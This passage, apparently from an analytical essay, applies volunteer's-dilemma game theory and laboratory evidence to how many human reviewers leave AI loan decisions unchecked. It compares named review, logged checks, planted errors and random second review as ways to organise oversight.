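With a fixed stake, the probability that nobody checks never exceeds 25%, however large the group. When blame is divided among the reviewers, it reaches 65% with three reviewers and 100% with four.

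In groups of two or three, these figures depend on everyone using the same mixed strategy. These groups also have an equilibrium in which one person checks every file, because even the 13.3-minute stake in a group of three exceeds the ten minutes a check takes. With five reviewers there is no such equilibrium, because each has a stake of only eight minutes and would lose by checking even if she were certain that nobody else would. Naming one of the five as the checker would not help unless she also bore more of the blame.

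Dividing the whole stake is an extreme assumption. A reviewer may also feel bad for the applicant, and that feeling need not shrink when she has more colleagues. If half of her stake is this feeling and the other half is blame divided among the reviewers, three reviewers leave 23% of files unread, and the figure approaches 50% in very large groups.

### Reviewers who differ in speed

Suppose Anna used to work in pensions and can check a file in 10 minutes, while Ben needs 20. They know each other's speed, and each has a stake of 40 minutes, so the ratio of checking time to stake is 0.25 for Anna and 0.5 for Ben.

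If both use mixed strategies, Ben must skip 25% of files to make Anna indifferent between checking and skipping, and Anna must skip 50% to make Ben indifferent. Ben therefore checks 75% of files and Anna only 50%, although she is twice as fast. As a result, 12.5% of files go unchecked, twice as many as with two reviewers of Anna's speed.

For n reviewers, Diekmann's general formula gives reviewer i a checking rate of

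p_i = 1 − R^(1/(n−1))/r_i,

where r_i is her own cost ratio and R is the product of everyone's ratios. The no-check probability is R^(1/(n−1)). The formula applies only if none of the resulting rates is negative. Diekmann illustrated the odd result with three people who see somebody drowning. Only one of them can swim, yet in the mixed equilibrium the other two are more likely to jump in.

This result is correct for one equilibrium, but the game has others. If Anna checks every file and Ben checks none, neither wants to change, and no file goes unread. The same is true with their roles reversed, but the difference in speed makes it much more natural for both to expect Anna to check.

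*Cost asymmetry and incomplete information in a volunteer's dilemma experiment* (Healy and Pate, 2018) tested which equilibrium people play. In a Los Angeles laboratory, 144 students each made 24 decisions in groups of two or six, with new group members every time. Everyone in a group earned $1 if somebody volunteered, and each player's cost of volunteering was either $0.20 or $0.60. The table covers pairs in which both players knew both costs.

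| Own cost | Partner's cost | Volunteer rate in the mixed equilibrium | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $0.60 | 40% | 92% |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 80% | 16% |
| $0.20 | $0.20 | 80% | 51% |
| $0.60 | $0.60 | 40% | 37% |

When two players had different costs, they came close to the equilibrium in which only the low-cost player volunteers. At the observed rates, about 7% of these unequal pairs would have no volunteer, compared with 24% of pairs in which both players had the low cost. The difference in cost presumably gave unequal pairs an obvious way to decide who should volunteer. In groups of six with three players at each cost, 53% of low-cost players volunteered, compared with 6.5% of high-cost players.

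*Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma* (Healy and Pate, 2009) reports that players still received $0.20 when nobody volunteered, whereas the later article gives this payoff as zero. If the payoff was $0.20, low-cost players in unequal pairs would volunteer 25% of the time in the mixed equilibrium and high-cost players 75%, which is even further from how players actually behaved.

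### Costs and group sizes that reviewers don't know

Reviewers often don't know how long a file would take their colleagues. Suppose each reviewer's time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, and only she knows it. As in Harsanyi's defence of the mixed equilibrium, each reviewer checks a file only if it would take her less than some threshold. In the symmetric equilibrium, the threshold divided by 40 minutes equals the probability that all of a reviewer's colleagues skip the file.

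| Reviewers | Longest check a reviewer will make (minutes) | Checking rate | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 | 67% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 10.0 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 7.0 | 35% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 22% | 8.5% |

The less busy reviewers now do the checking, so the paradox about Anna and Ben disappears. Ben no longer has to check often to keep Anna in particular indifferent between checking and not checking, because neither knows how busy the other is.

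The probability that nobody checks rises as the group grows to three reviewers and then falls, because a large group is likely to include someone who can read the file in a few minutes. This happens only if checking times vary widely. If every check takes between 9 and 11 minutes, larger groups are still more likely to leave the file unchecked. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, likewise found that larger groups may be more likely to succeed if uncertainty about costs and benefits is high enough. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma*, show that with private costs, players' average payoff always rises with group size, even where the probability of success does not.

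Hiding reviewers' costs from one another may leave more files unchecked, even if reviewers volunteer more often. In half of Healy and Pate's sessions, players knew only their own cost. They volunteered 47% of the time, compared with 38% in the sessions where players knew one another's costs. But with costs hidden, no one volunteered in 21% of pairs and 19% of groups of six, compared with 18.5% and 14% when players knew one another's costs and could coordinate better.

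Reviewers may also not know how many colleagues could check a file, for instance because some are on leave. Hillenbrand and Winter replace the probability that all colleagues skip with its average over the possible group sizes:

r = Σ h(n)(1 − p)^(n−1),

where h(n) is the probability that the group has n members. In a group that certainly has three members, each checks 50% of files. If two, three and four members are equally likely, each checks 55%, and the no-check probability falls from 12.5% to 11.3%. If one, three and five are equally likely, each reviewer has a one-third chance of being alone. That already exceeds the cost ratio of 0.25, so everyone checks every file.

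Hillenbrand and Winter prove that spreading out the possible group sizes around the same average never lowers the checking rate in the symmetric equilibrium. In their laboratory experiment in Bonn, people volunteered more when the group size could range from two to four than when it was exactly three, and the increase was much larger than the theory predicted. The rate rose further, to 61%, when the size could be one, three or five, but this increase was smaller than predicted. People therefore seem to have responded more to the presence of uncertainty than to its extent.

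They also argue that uncertainty removes the equilibria in which one designated person volunteers, because that person may be absent. This seems too strong for an office where everyone knows who the designated reviewer is. If she is there 90% of the time, a colleague can expect to gain 36 minutes by skipping the check and 30 by doing it. The arrangement would break down only if she were absent more than 25% of the time.

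### Seeing what earlier reviewers did

Now suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla look at the queue in that order, each needs ten minutes to check a file, and the software reliably shows whether anyone has examined it. If a file is still unread when Carla sees it, she gains 30 minutes by checking it and nothing by skipping it, so she checks. Anna and Ben can predict this, so they skip, and Carla checks every file.

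Reasoning backwards from the last decision gives a single answer, but it assumes that every reviewer would check when alone, and the result changes a great deal without that assumption. An earlier reviewer skips whenever she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that somebody after her will check, because skipping is then worth more than the 30 minutes she gets from checking.

Suppose 80% of staff are willing to check. Carla will then check an unread file with probability 80%, which is high enough for Ben and Anna to leave it to her. All three have access to the file, but nobody reads it when Carla is unwilling. The table compares this with the game in which nobody can see what the others did.

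| Willing share | Nobody checks, in sequence with visible checks | Nobody checks, simultaneous choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 9% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 16% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 34% | 34% |

When 70% or 60% of staff are willing to check, Carla is no longer reliable enough for Ben to skip the file, so he checks too if he is willing. Anna still leaves the file to the two of them. In this example, showing reviewers one another's checks therefore helps if more than 87.5% of staff are willing, which is also the share above which one reviewer is more reliable than three who choose simultaneously. It also helps if the share is between about 65% and 75%, because Ben then backs Carla up and the chance that both are unwilling is below 12.5%.

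Experiments give further reasons not to rely too heavily on the last person. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a two-person game in which the second player sometimes punished a first player who had given little by giving less than would have been best for herself. Carla might similarly refuse to keep rescuing colleagues who leave her all the work. In *Volunteering a Public Service*, groups needed one person to take on a costly leadership role, and everyone could wait for somebody else to do it. Backward reasoning singled out one equilibrium, but players did not treat it as the obvious way to play.

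Often the software shows only that a colleague approved the file. Suppose reviewers who skip a check approve the file anyway. Anna may have read the file and found no error before approving it, or she may not have opened it. If errors are rare, her approval should barely change Ben's estimate of the probability that she checked. The reviewers are then back in the simultaneous game, even though they act hours apart, and nobody checks about 12.5% of files.

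The result could be worse if Ben and Carla assumed that approved files had been checked. Anna could approve a file without opening it, and neither of them would look at it. This could not be an equilibrium among people who understood what the others were doing, but new employees might take a while to find that out.

### When one check is not enough

A bank might decide that a refusal is safe only if at least two people have examined it. With three reviewers, a check by one of them then matters only if exactly one of her two colleagues also checks. The equilibrium condition is

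2p(1 − p) = 0.25,

which has two solutions, p = 0.146 and p = 0.854. Nobody checking is also an equilibrium, because a single check would achieve nothing.

| Checking rate of each | Nobody checks | Fewer than two check | Expected payoff (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 14.6% | 62% | 94% | 0.9 |
| 85.4% | 0.3% | 5.8% | 29.1 |

In the best of these equilibria, requiring a second check almost eliminates files that nobody reads, but in the worst, nobody ever checks. The middle equilibrium, where reviewers check 14.6% of the time, is a tipping point. If the rate is slightly lower, one more check is too unlikely to matter and the rate falls to zero, but if it is slightly higher, checking becomes worthwhile and the rate climbs towards 85.4%.

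A pair in which both members must check avoids some of this difficulty. If Anna expects Ben to check every file, she cannot free ride on him, because her own check is also needed. Both checking every file is therefore an equilibrium with no failures. Both keep checking as long as each expects the other to check at least 25% of the time, and below that both stop.

Some groups need a fixed number of checks, more than one but fewer than they have members. Nöldeke and Peña prove that in the best symmetric equilibrium for such groups, the checking rate, the players' payoff and the probability of success all fall as the group grows. For example, when two checks are needed, a group of three fails 5.8% of the time, a group of four 14% and a group of ten 28%. In the tipping-point equilibrium, the payoff rises as the group grows, and the probability of success can rise or fall.

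In large enough groups, there may be no symmetric equilibrium in which anyone checks. At a cost ratio of 0.25, this never happens when the bank needs two or three checks. When it needs four, however, nobody checks in the only symmetric equilibrium for groups of seventeen or more, because each reviewer would be pivotal less than 25% of the time even at the most favorable checking rate.

These results change if the required number of checks grows with the group. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, study tasks that succeed if no more than a fixed number of people shirk. Suppose at most one reviewer can skip the check. In the best equilibrium, each reviewer's checking rate rises from 85% in a group of three to 96% in a group of ten, and the failure rate falls slightly, from 5.8% to 5.3%. If checking takes more effort, the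 failure rate can instead rise with group size.

The larger group is also much more fragile. Three reviewers can recover from a period of less checking as long as each still checks at least 15% of the time, but with ten reviewers, each must still check at least 77% of the time. In the larger group, a few people who fall behind on their work could therefore make checking pointless for everyone else.

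Reviewers who can see how many checks a file has received may still not complete the required number. In *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) analyse groups whose members have private costs and can wait to see who commits first. Such a group always has some chance of success, but it can also stop before enough members have committed. A large group either succeeds immediately or never succeeds.

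## Assigning reviewers to AI decisions, a worked comparison

In most of the examples so far, a reviewer's stake was a fixed 40 minutes per file. When people review an AI system's decisions, the stake depends on how often the system is wrong, because a check changes nothing unless there is an error to find. Let e be the error rate and L what a reviewer personally loses when an error gets through. If a check always finds an error that is there, then

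b = eL.

Suppose that a check takes c = 1 unit of work, where one unit is ten minutes. Each reviewer loses L = 400 units, or about 67 hours, when an error gets through, and 1% of decisions are wrong. The stake is then 0.01 × 400 = 4 units, and the cost ratio is 0.25, as before. A reviewer who would give up more than a week's work to prevent an error gains only 40 minutes, on average, from having a file checked, because 99 files in 100 contain no error.

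### Three reviewers and 3,000 decisions

A bank has three reviewers and 3,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong. Under pooled review, all three reviewers are responsible for every decision. Under named review, each reviewer is solely responsible for 1,000 decisions. The table compares the two rules when all reviewers would check a decision if they were the only one responsible for it, and when only 60% would.

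| | Pooled, all willing | Named, all willing | Pooled, 60% willing | Named, 60% willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 4,500 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 1,800 |
| Decisions that nobody checks | 375 | 0 | 375 | 1,200 |
| Errors that get through | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 | 12 |

When everybody is willing, named review is better for everyone. Under pooled review, each reviewer checks half of all decisions, or 1,500, and 12.5% go unchecked. The 4,500 checks cover only 2,625 decisions, so 1,875 of them duplicate a colleague's work. Each reviewer loses 1,500 units to checking and another 1,500 to the errors that get through, as much as if she checked all 3,000 decisions herself. Under named review she loses 1,000.

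When only 60% of reviewers are willing to check, pooled review leaves fewer decisions unchecked than named review. Named review leaves 40% unchecked because nobody picks up the decisions that an unwilling reviewer ignores. Under pooled review, the willing reviewers make up for the others by raising their checking rate to 83%. These figures are averages over many teams of three. About 6% of such teams have no willing member and check nothing, and they account for more than half of the average of 375 unchecked decisions.

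Pooled review needs 2,700 more checks than named review in this case, and stops 8.25 more errors. That is 327 checks, or about 55 hours of work, for each additional error stopped. Named review is still the better choice if the harm an error does to the bank and the applicant together is less than the cost of those 55 hours.

To choose between the rules, an organisation therefore needs to know what share of its reviewers would check if they were alone, what their cost ratio is, and how much harm an error does. In this example, the better rule changes when that share crosses 87.5%. It also needs to know how often a check finds an error and whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

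The willing share is probably the easiest of these to measure. The bank could assign files by name for a month and record how many each reviewer actually examines, although people may behave better during a trial. The results might make pooled review unnecessary, because the bank could assign files only to the reviewers who examine them. If two of the three do, they can check every decision by taking 1,500 each.

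### When the AI system becomes more accurate

A bank might hope to solve the problem by buying a better AI system. If reviewers went on checking half of all files, halving the error rate would halve the number of errors that get through. But a lower error rate also lowers each reviewer's stake, so she has less reason to check. For n willing reviewers under pooled review, the overall effect follows in three steps:

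1. The cost ratio is c/(eL), which rises as e falls.
2. The no-check probability is therefore (c/(eL))^(n/(n−1)).
3. An error gets through when the decision is wrong and nobody checks it. The share of decisions for which this happens is e multiplied by the no-check probability, or e^(−1/(n−1)) × (c/L)^(n/(n−1)).

The exponent of e in the last expression is negative, so more errors get through as the AI system improves. This continues until the error rate falls to c/L, or 0.25% in the example, where the cost ratio reaches 1. Below that rate nobody checks and every error gets through, so further improvements in accuracy once again reduce the number that do.

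| Error rate | Cost ratio | Checking rate of three reviewers | Decisions that nobody checks | Errors that get through, per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.125 | 65% | 4.4% | 0.88 |
| 1% | 0.25 | 50% | 12.5% | 1.25 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 29% | 35.4% | 1.77 |
| 0.25% | 1 | 0% | 100% | 2.50 |
| 0.125% | 2 | 0% | 100% | 1.25 |

When the AI system makes half as many errors, 41% more errors reach applicants. The system must make only an eighth as many errors before the number reaching applicants falls back to its original level. The increase also depends on the number of reviewers. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the number of errors that reach applicants doubles with two reviewers, from 0.63 to 1.25 per thousand decisions, but rises only from 2.14 to 2.31 with ten.

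In equilibrium, each reviewer is indifferent between checking a decision and skipping it. This requires the probability that the decision is wrong and both her colleagues skip it to equal c/L, or 0.25%. When fewer decisions are wrong, her colleagues must skip more of them to keep that probability the same. An error gets through if she skips the decision too. When the error rate halves, her probability of skipping rises from 50% to 71%, so the share of all decisions that are wrong and go unchecked rises from 0.125% to 0.177%.

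The better system doesn't benefit the reviewers either. The time they save on checks equals what they lose from additional errors, so each still loses a total of one unit per decision.

These are consequences of the model, and nobody appears to have observed them in a real review team. They depend on several assumptions:

- Reviewers know the error rate or learn it from experience. If they go on checking as before, a better system simply lets fewer errors through.
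- All decisions look equally likely to be wrong.
- A check takes the same time whatever the error rate, and always finds the error. A better system may leave only subtle errors, which would make checking slower and less reliable.
- A reviewer's loss from an error stays the same. If errors attract more attention as they become rarer, L may rise. It would have to double each time the error rate halved to keep the checking rate constant.
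- Reviewers are alike, choose without seeing one another's checks, and have settled into the symmetric equilibrium. Laboratory groups of three came close to its volunteer rate, but larger groups volunteered more.

The second assumption matters most in practice, because many AI systems can report a confidence level. Suppose that 1,000 decisions contain ten errors, and that nine of them are among 100 decisions that the system marks as uncertain. The error rate among those 100 is 9%, so each of three reviewers checks 83% of them, and all three skip a given decision about once in 200 times. Nobody checks the other 900, so the remaining error gets through. On average, 1.04 errors get through instead of 1.25, and the team makes 250 checks instead of 1,500.

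Under named review, a willing reviewer who is alone with a file will check it as long as the error rate is above 0.25%, so no errors get through. Just below that rate she stops checking, and nearly 2.5 errors per thousand files get through.

Real reviewers can also keep reviewing but read less carefully. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model one worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into verifying the result. As in b = eL, the benefit of verifying is proportional to the probability that the AI is wrong. They show that a better AI system can lead some rational workers to delegate too much and verify too little, which makes their work less valuable to the institution.

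In one of the detection formulas, each minute of reading finds a fixed share of the errors still undiscovered. Suppose that share is about 22%, the burden of verifying is proportional to the time spent, and an undetected error is as bad for the reviewer as losing 4,000 minutes, as in the bank example. She stops reading when another minute would reduce her expected loss by only a minute. At an error rate of 1% she reads for 9.2 minutes, and at 0.5% for 6.4 minutes. In both cases one error per thousand decisions gets through. Halving the error rate therefore saves her time but doesn't benefit applicants, even when she has no colleagues to rely on.

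### How people review what an AI system produces

An online fact-checking experiment provides evidence that people put in less effort when an AI system seems more reliable. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true and paid them for accuracy. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, based on the output of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

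Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. They had no colleagues to leave the work to, so they were responding only to the AI. This result supports the assumption that effort depends on the chance of an error, but the response was weaker than the model implies. Reviewers who cared only about time and accuracy would have spent almost no time on statements where the AI was certain.

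A second experiment compared people who saw the AI's probability with people who didn't. Those who saw it spent 44.6 seconds on each statement instead of 48.3 and used outside sources 9% less often. This made their own judgement, apart from the AI's information, 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated very likely to be false. Averaged over all statements, it was only about 0.1 points less accurate.

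Participants' overconfidence did more damage. When the AI was confident, they would have scored higher by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people trusting their own judgement too much rather than trusting the AI too little. In the models so far, a check either finds an error or does nothing, but a real reviewer can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

The same researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to it as they had to GPT-4o. With web search, it judged 86.4% of statements correctly. If people made every final decision with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. If they decided only the 13.9% of cases where the AI was least certain, accuracy would be 86.7%. That would be 0.3 or 0.4 points better than full automation, compared with a gain of more than two points for GPT-4o. These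 statements are very different from loan files, and an error rate of 14% is much higher than the bank's 1%, but the estimates support sending people the uncertain cases rather than all of them.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tests more directly how a reviewer responds to the error rate, although its reviewer was an AI model. The model checked figures in AI-written drafts against company accounts, and the researchers told it how often the drafts were wrong. It checked more when they gave a higher error rate, but the increase did not match what their formula predicted.

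People may also leave an error uncorrected even when it is easy to see. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in Greece in which 1,339 teachers each received a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half read that an AI system had.

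| Version | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too low (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too high (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The difference was 0.2 points in the raw averages and 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' characteristics. When the mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. In both versions, teachers ended up well over a point from the fair mark on average, regardless of the label. They had little reason to be careful, since nobody's real grade was at stake and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. But the loan applicant is like the student whose mark is too low, and his reviewer would have to find the severance payment without a list of what was right and wrong.

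Other reviewers have done better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who used an AI assistant to check whether court cases met the requirements for a judgment against an absent defendant. They followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. They generally did better than people without the assistant, and better than the assistant alone.

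Research on control rooms, unlike those experiments, gave reviewers a colleague. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system made 144 diagnoses. People who worked alone fully checked 112 of them on average, while people who thought a partner shared the task checked 85. Two partners together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone, though the sample was small. Domeinski and others had already reported in 2007 that people check less when they believe a crewmate is monitoring too. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than individuals. When participants expected individual feedback afterwards, each checked about as much as someone working alone, and pairs found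 more failures. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that expecting individual feedback reduced the drop in effort.

Those studies compare one person with two, and a simulated plant differs from an AI system that decides about people. No published experiment appears to have given the same AI decisions to different numbers of independent human reviewers, such as one, three and five, and counted how many decisions nobody checked. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, used daily changes in team size to study how much an algorithm helped, but its teams decided together and it could not compare them with individuals. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied the number of AI advisers from one to five while a single person made the decision. The predictions for three or more pooled reviewers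 therefore rest on the volunteer's dilemma and on evidence from other kinds of work.

### Four ways to organise the checks

The table compares four options for the bank's 3,000 decisions. The first replaces pooled review, and the other three add to it.

| Option | Cost for 3,000 decisions | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Named reviewer | 3,000 checks (500 hours), plus cover for absences | The named person would not check alone |
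| Logged check | Software, and staff time to examine the records | Faking a record saves more effort than the reviewer's stake is worth |
| Planted errors, scored individually | 60 extra checks (10 hours), plus the work of writing 60 convincing errors | Reviewers recognise them, or the bank scores only the team |
| Random second review of 10% of decisions | 300 extra checks (50 hours) | Errors are rare, or the second reviewer relies on the first |

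A named reviewer cannot leave the file to a colleague, but she may still leave it to the AI system. According to the newspaper column *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?*, one study found that people working alongside a robot paid less attention to detail than people working alone. A formal statement that the decision is hers may not prevent this. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 doctors in China each diagnosed ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. Different groups read different statements about who was responsible.

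| Statement about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| The doctor is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Doctor and AI developer are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Responsibility prompts when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

The statement of full responsibility made almost no difference, though with 24 doctors in each group the trial could have missed an effect of several percentage points. The statement of equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy (p = 0.07), and it clearly worsened the match between doctors' confidence and their results. Only the statement shown at the moment of disagreement helped. For the bank, this suggests that naming a reviewer settles who opens the file but does little to improve how well she reads it. Prompts shown when she disagrees with the AI might improve her reading, provided that she forms her own view before seeing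 the AI's. Otherwise, there may be no disagreement to trigger them.

A log records whether she opened the file at all. Cymek and colleagues recorded every click in their simulated plant and counted a diagnosis as checked only if the participant had opened both readings needed to verify it. A bank could similarly record whether a reviewer opened the applicant's bank statements as well as the AI's summary.

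The log's weakness is that reviewers can click without reading. Suppose the bank punishes missing records so heavily that nobody risks one. A named reviewer can then read the file, which takes c minutes, or fake the record, which takes k minutes and leaves her with the expected loss from an undetected error, eL, also measured in minutes. She reads the file only if c is less than k + eL. For a reviewer who cares less than her colleagues, eL might be five minutes rather than 40. Without a log, she would not make a ten-minute check. With one, she would do so only if faking a convincing record took more than five minutes. Opening two documents takes a few seconds, so she would fake the record.

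Spending the software budget on making checks easier instead would lower c and make people more willing to check, but it would help applicants only if the checks still found the errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display that people use to check the steps an AI agent has taken. In a test, 12 participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

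Planted errors can show whether a reviewer notices mistakes, which a log cannot. The bank would add wrong decisions to the queue, record who caught them, and make sure that no letter went out for any the reviewer missed. If it adds 60 to the 3,000 real decisions, about 2% of each reviewer's files will contain a planted error. The reviewer with a five-minute stake needs another five minutes' worth of incentive per file, so the penalty for missing a planted error must be equivalent to about four hours of work. It could be a few hours of retraining.

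The bank must score each reviewer individually. If it tells reviewers only how many planted errors the team missed, each can again leave the checking to the others, as people did in the control-room experiments when only the team's performance counted. Twenty planted errors per reviewer give only a rough score, because someone who catches 75% on average could easily catch anywhere from 11 to 19, so the bank would have to combine several months of results before acting on them. Reviewers may also learn to look for the kinds of error that the bank plants and overlook the rest.

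A random second review can find errors of kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it is a much weaker check on whether the first reviewer did her work. If she skips a file, the second reviewer exposes her only if the bank selects that file (a 10% chance) and it contains an error (a 1% chance). On average, this exposes one skipped file in 1,000, compared with one in 50 for planted errors. To have the same effect on the reviewer with the five-minute stake, the penalty would have to be worth about 83 hours.

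The second reviewer also has an incentive problem. If first reviewers catch 90% of errors, only 0.1% of the files that reach her still contain one. That is below the 0.25% at which even a reviewer with the full stake stops checking, so a careful colleague weakens her incentive to check just as a very accurate AI system would. The bank can avoid this by mixing second reviews into the ordinary queue without marking them, and by showing the AI's original decision rather than the first reviewer's. Across all the files a reviewer sees, the chance of an error that only she can stop is then about 0.8%, high enough to make checking worthwhile.

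Hiding the AI's recommendation from the second reviewer at first may also help. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who saw a misleading recommendation first had 42% lower odds of a correct answer than those who had no AI. Those who made their own judgement first did about as well as those without AI. But such a reviewer has to assess the whole file, which would probably take longer than ten minutes.

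Periodic second reviews might also keep people alert. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes requiring people to review a sample of the alerts that an automated security system handles by itself, and keeping records of the rest for later audit. It does not test this design.

For a bank with willing staff and an error rate of 1%, a named reviewer and a few planted errors would be a sensible start. The planted errors require a fifth as many checks as the second reviews and put far more pressure on a reviewer who skips files. Second reviews become more useful when the bank does not know what kinds of mistake its AI system makes.

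If an AI system is very accurate, it may not be worth having people check every decision. At an error rate of 0.1%, even a reviewer who loses 400 units from an error has a stake of only four minutes, so she would not check without a further incentive. With planted errors in 2% of files, a penalty worth five hours of work would be enough to make her check them all. But the three reviewers would then spend 510 hours to stop three errors, or 170 hours for each, compared with 17 hours at an error rate of 1%. If the harm from an error is worth less than 170 hours of work, the bank would do better to have people check only the decisions that the system marks as uncertain, plus a random sample of the others.
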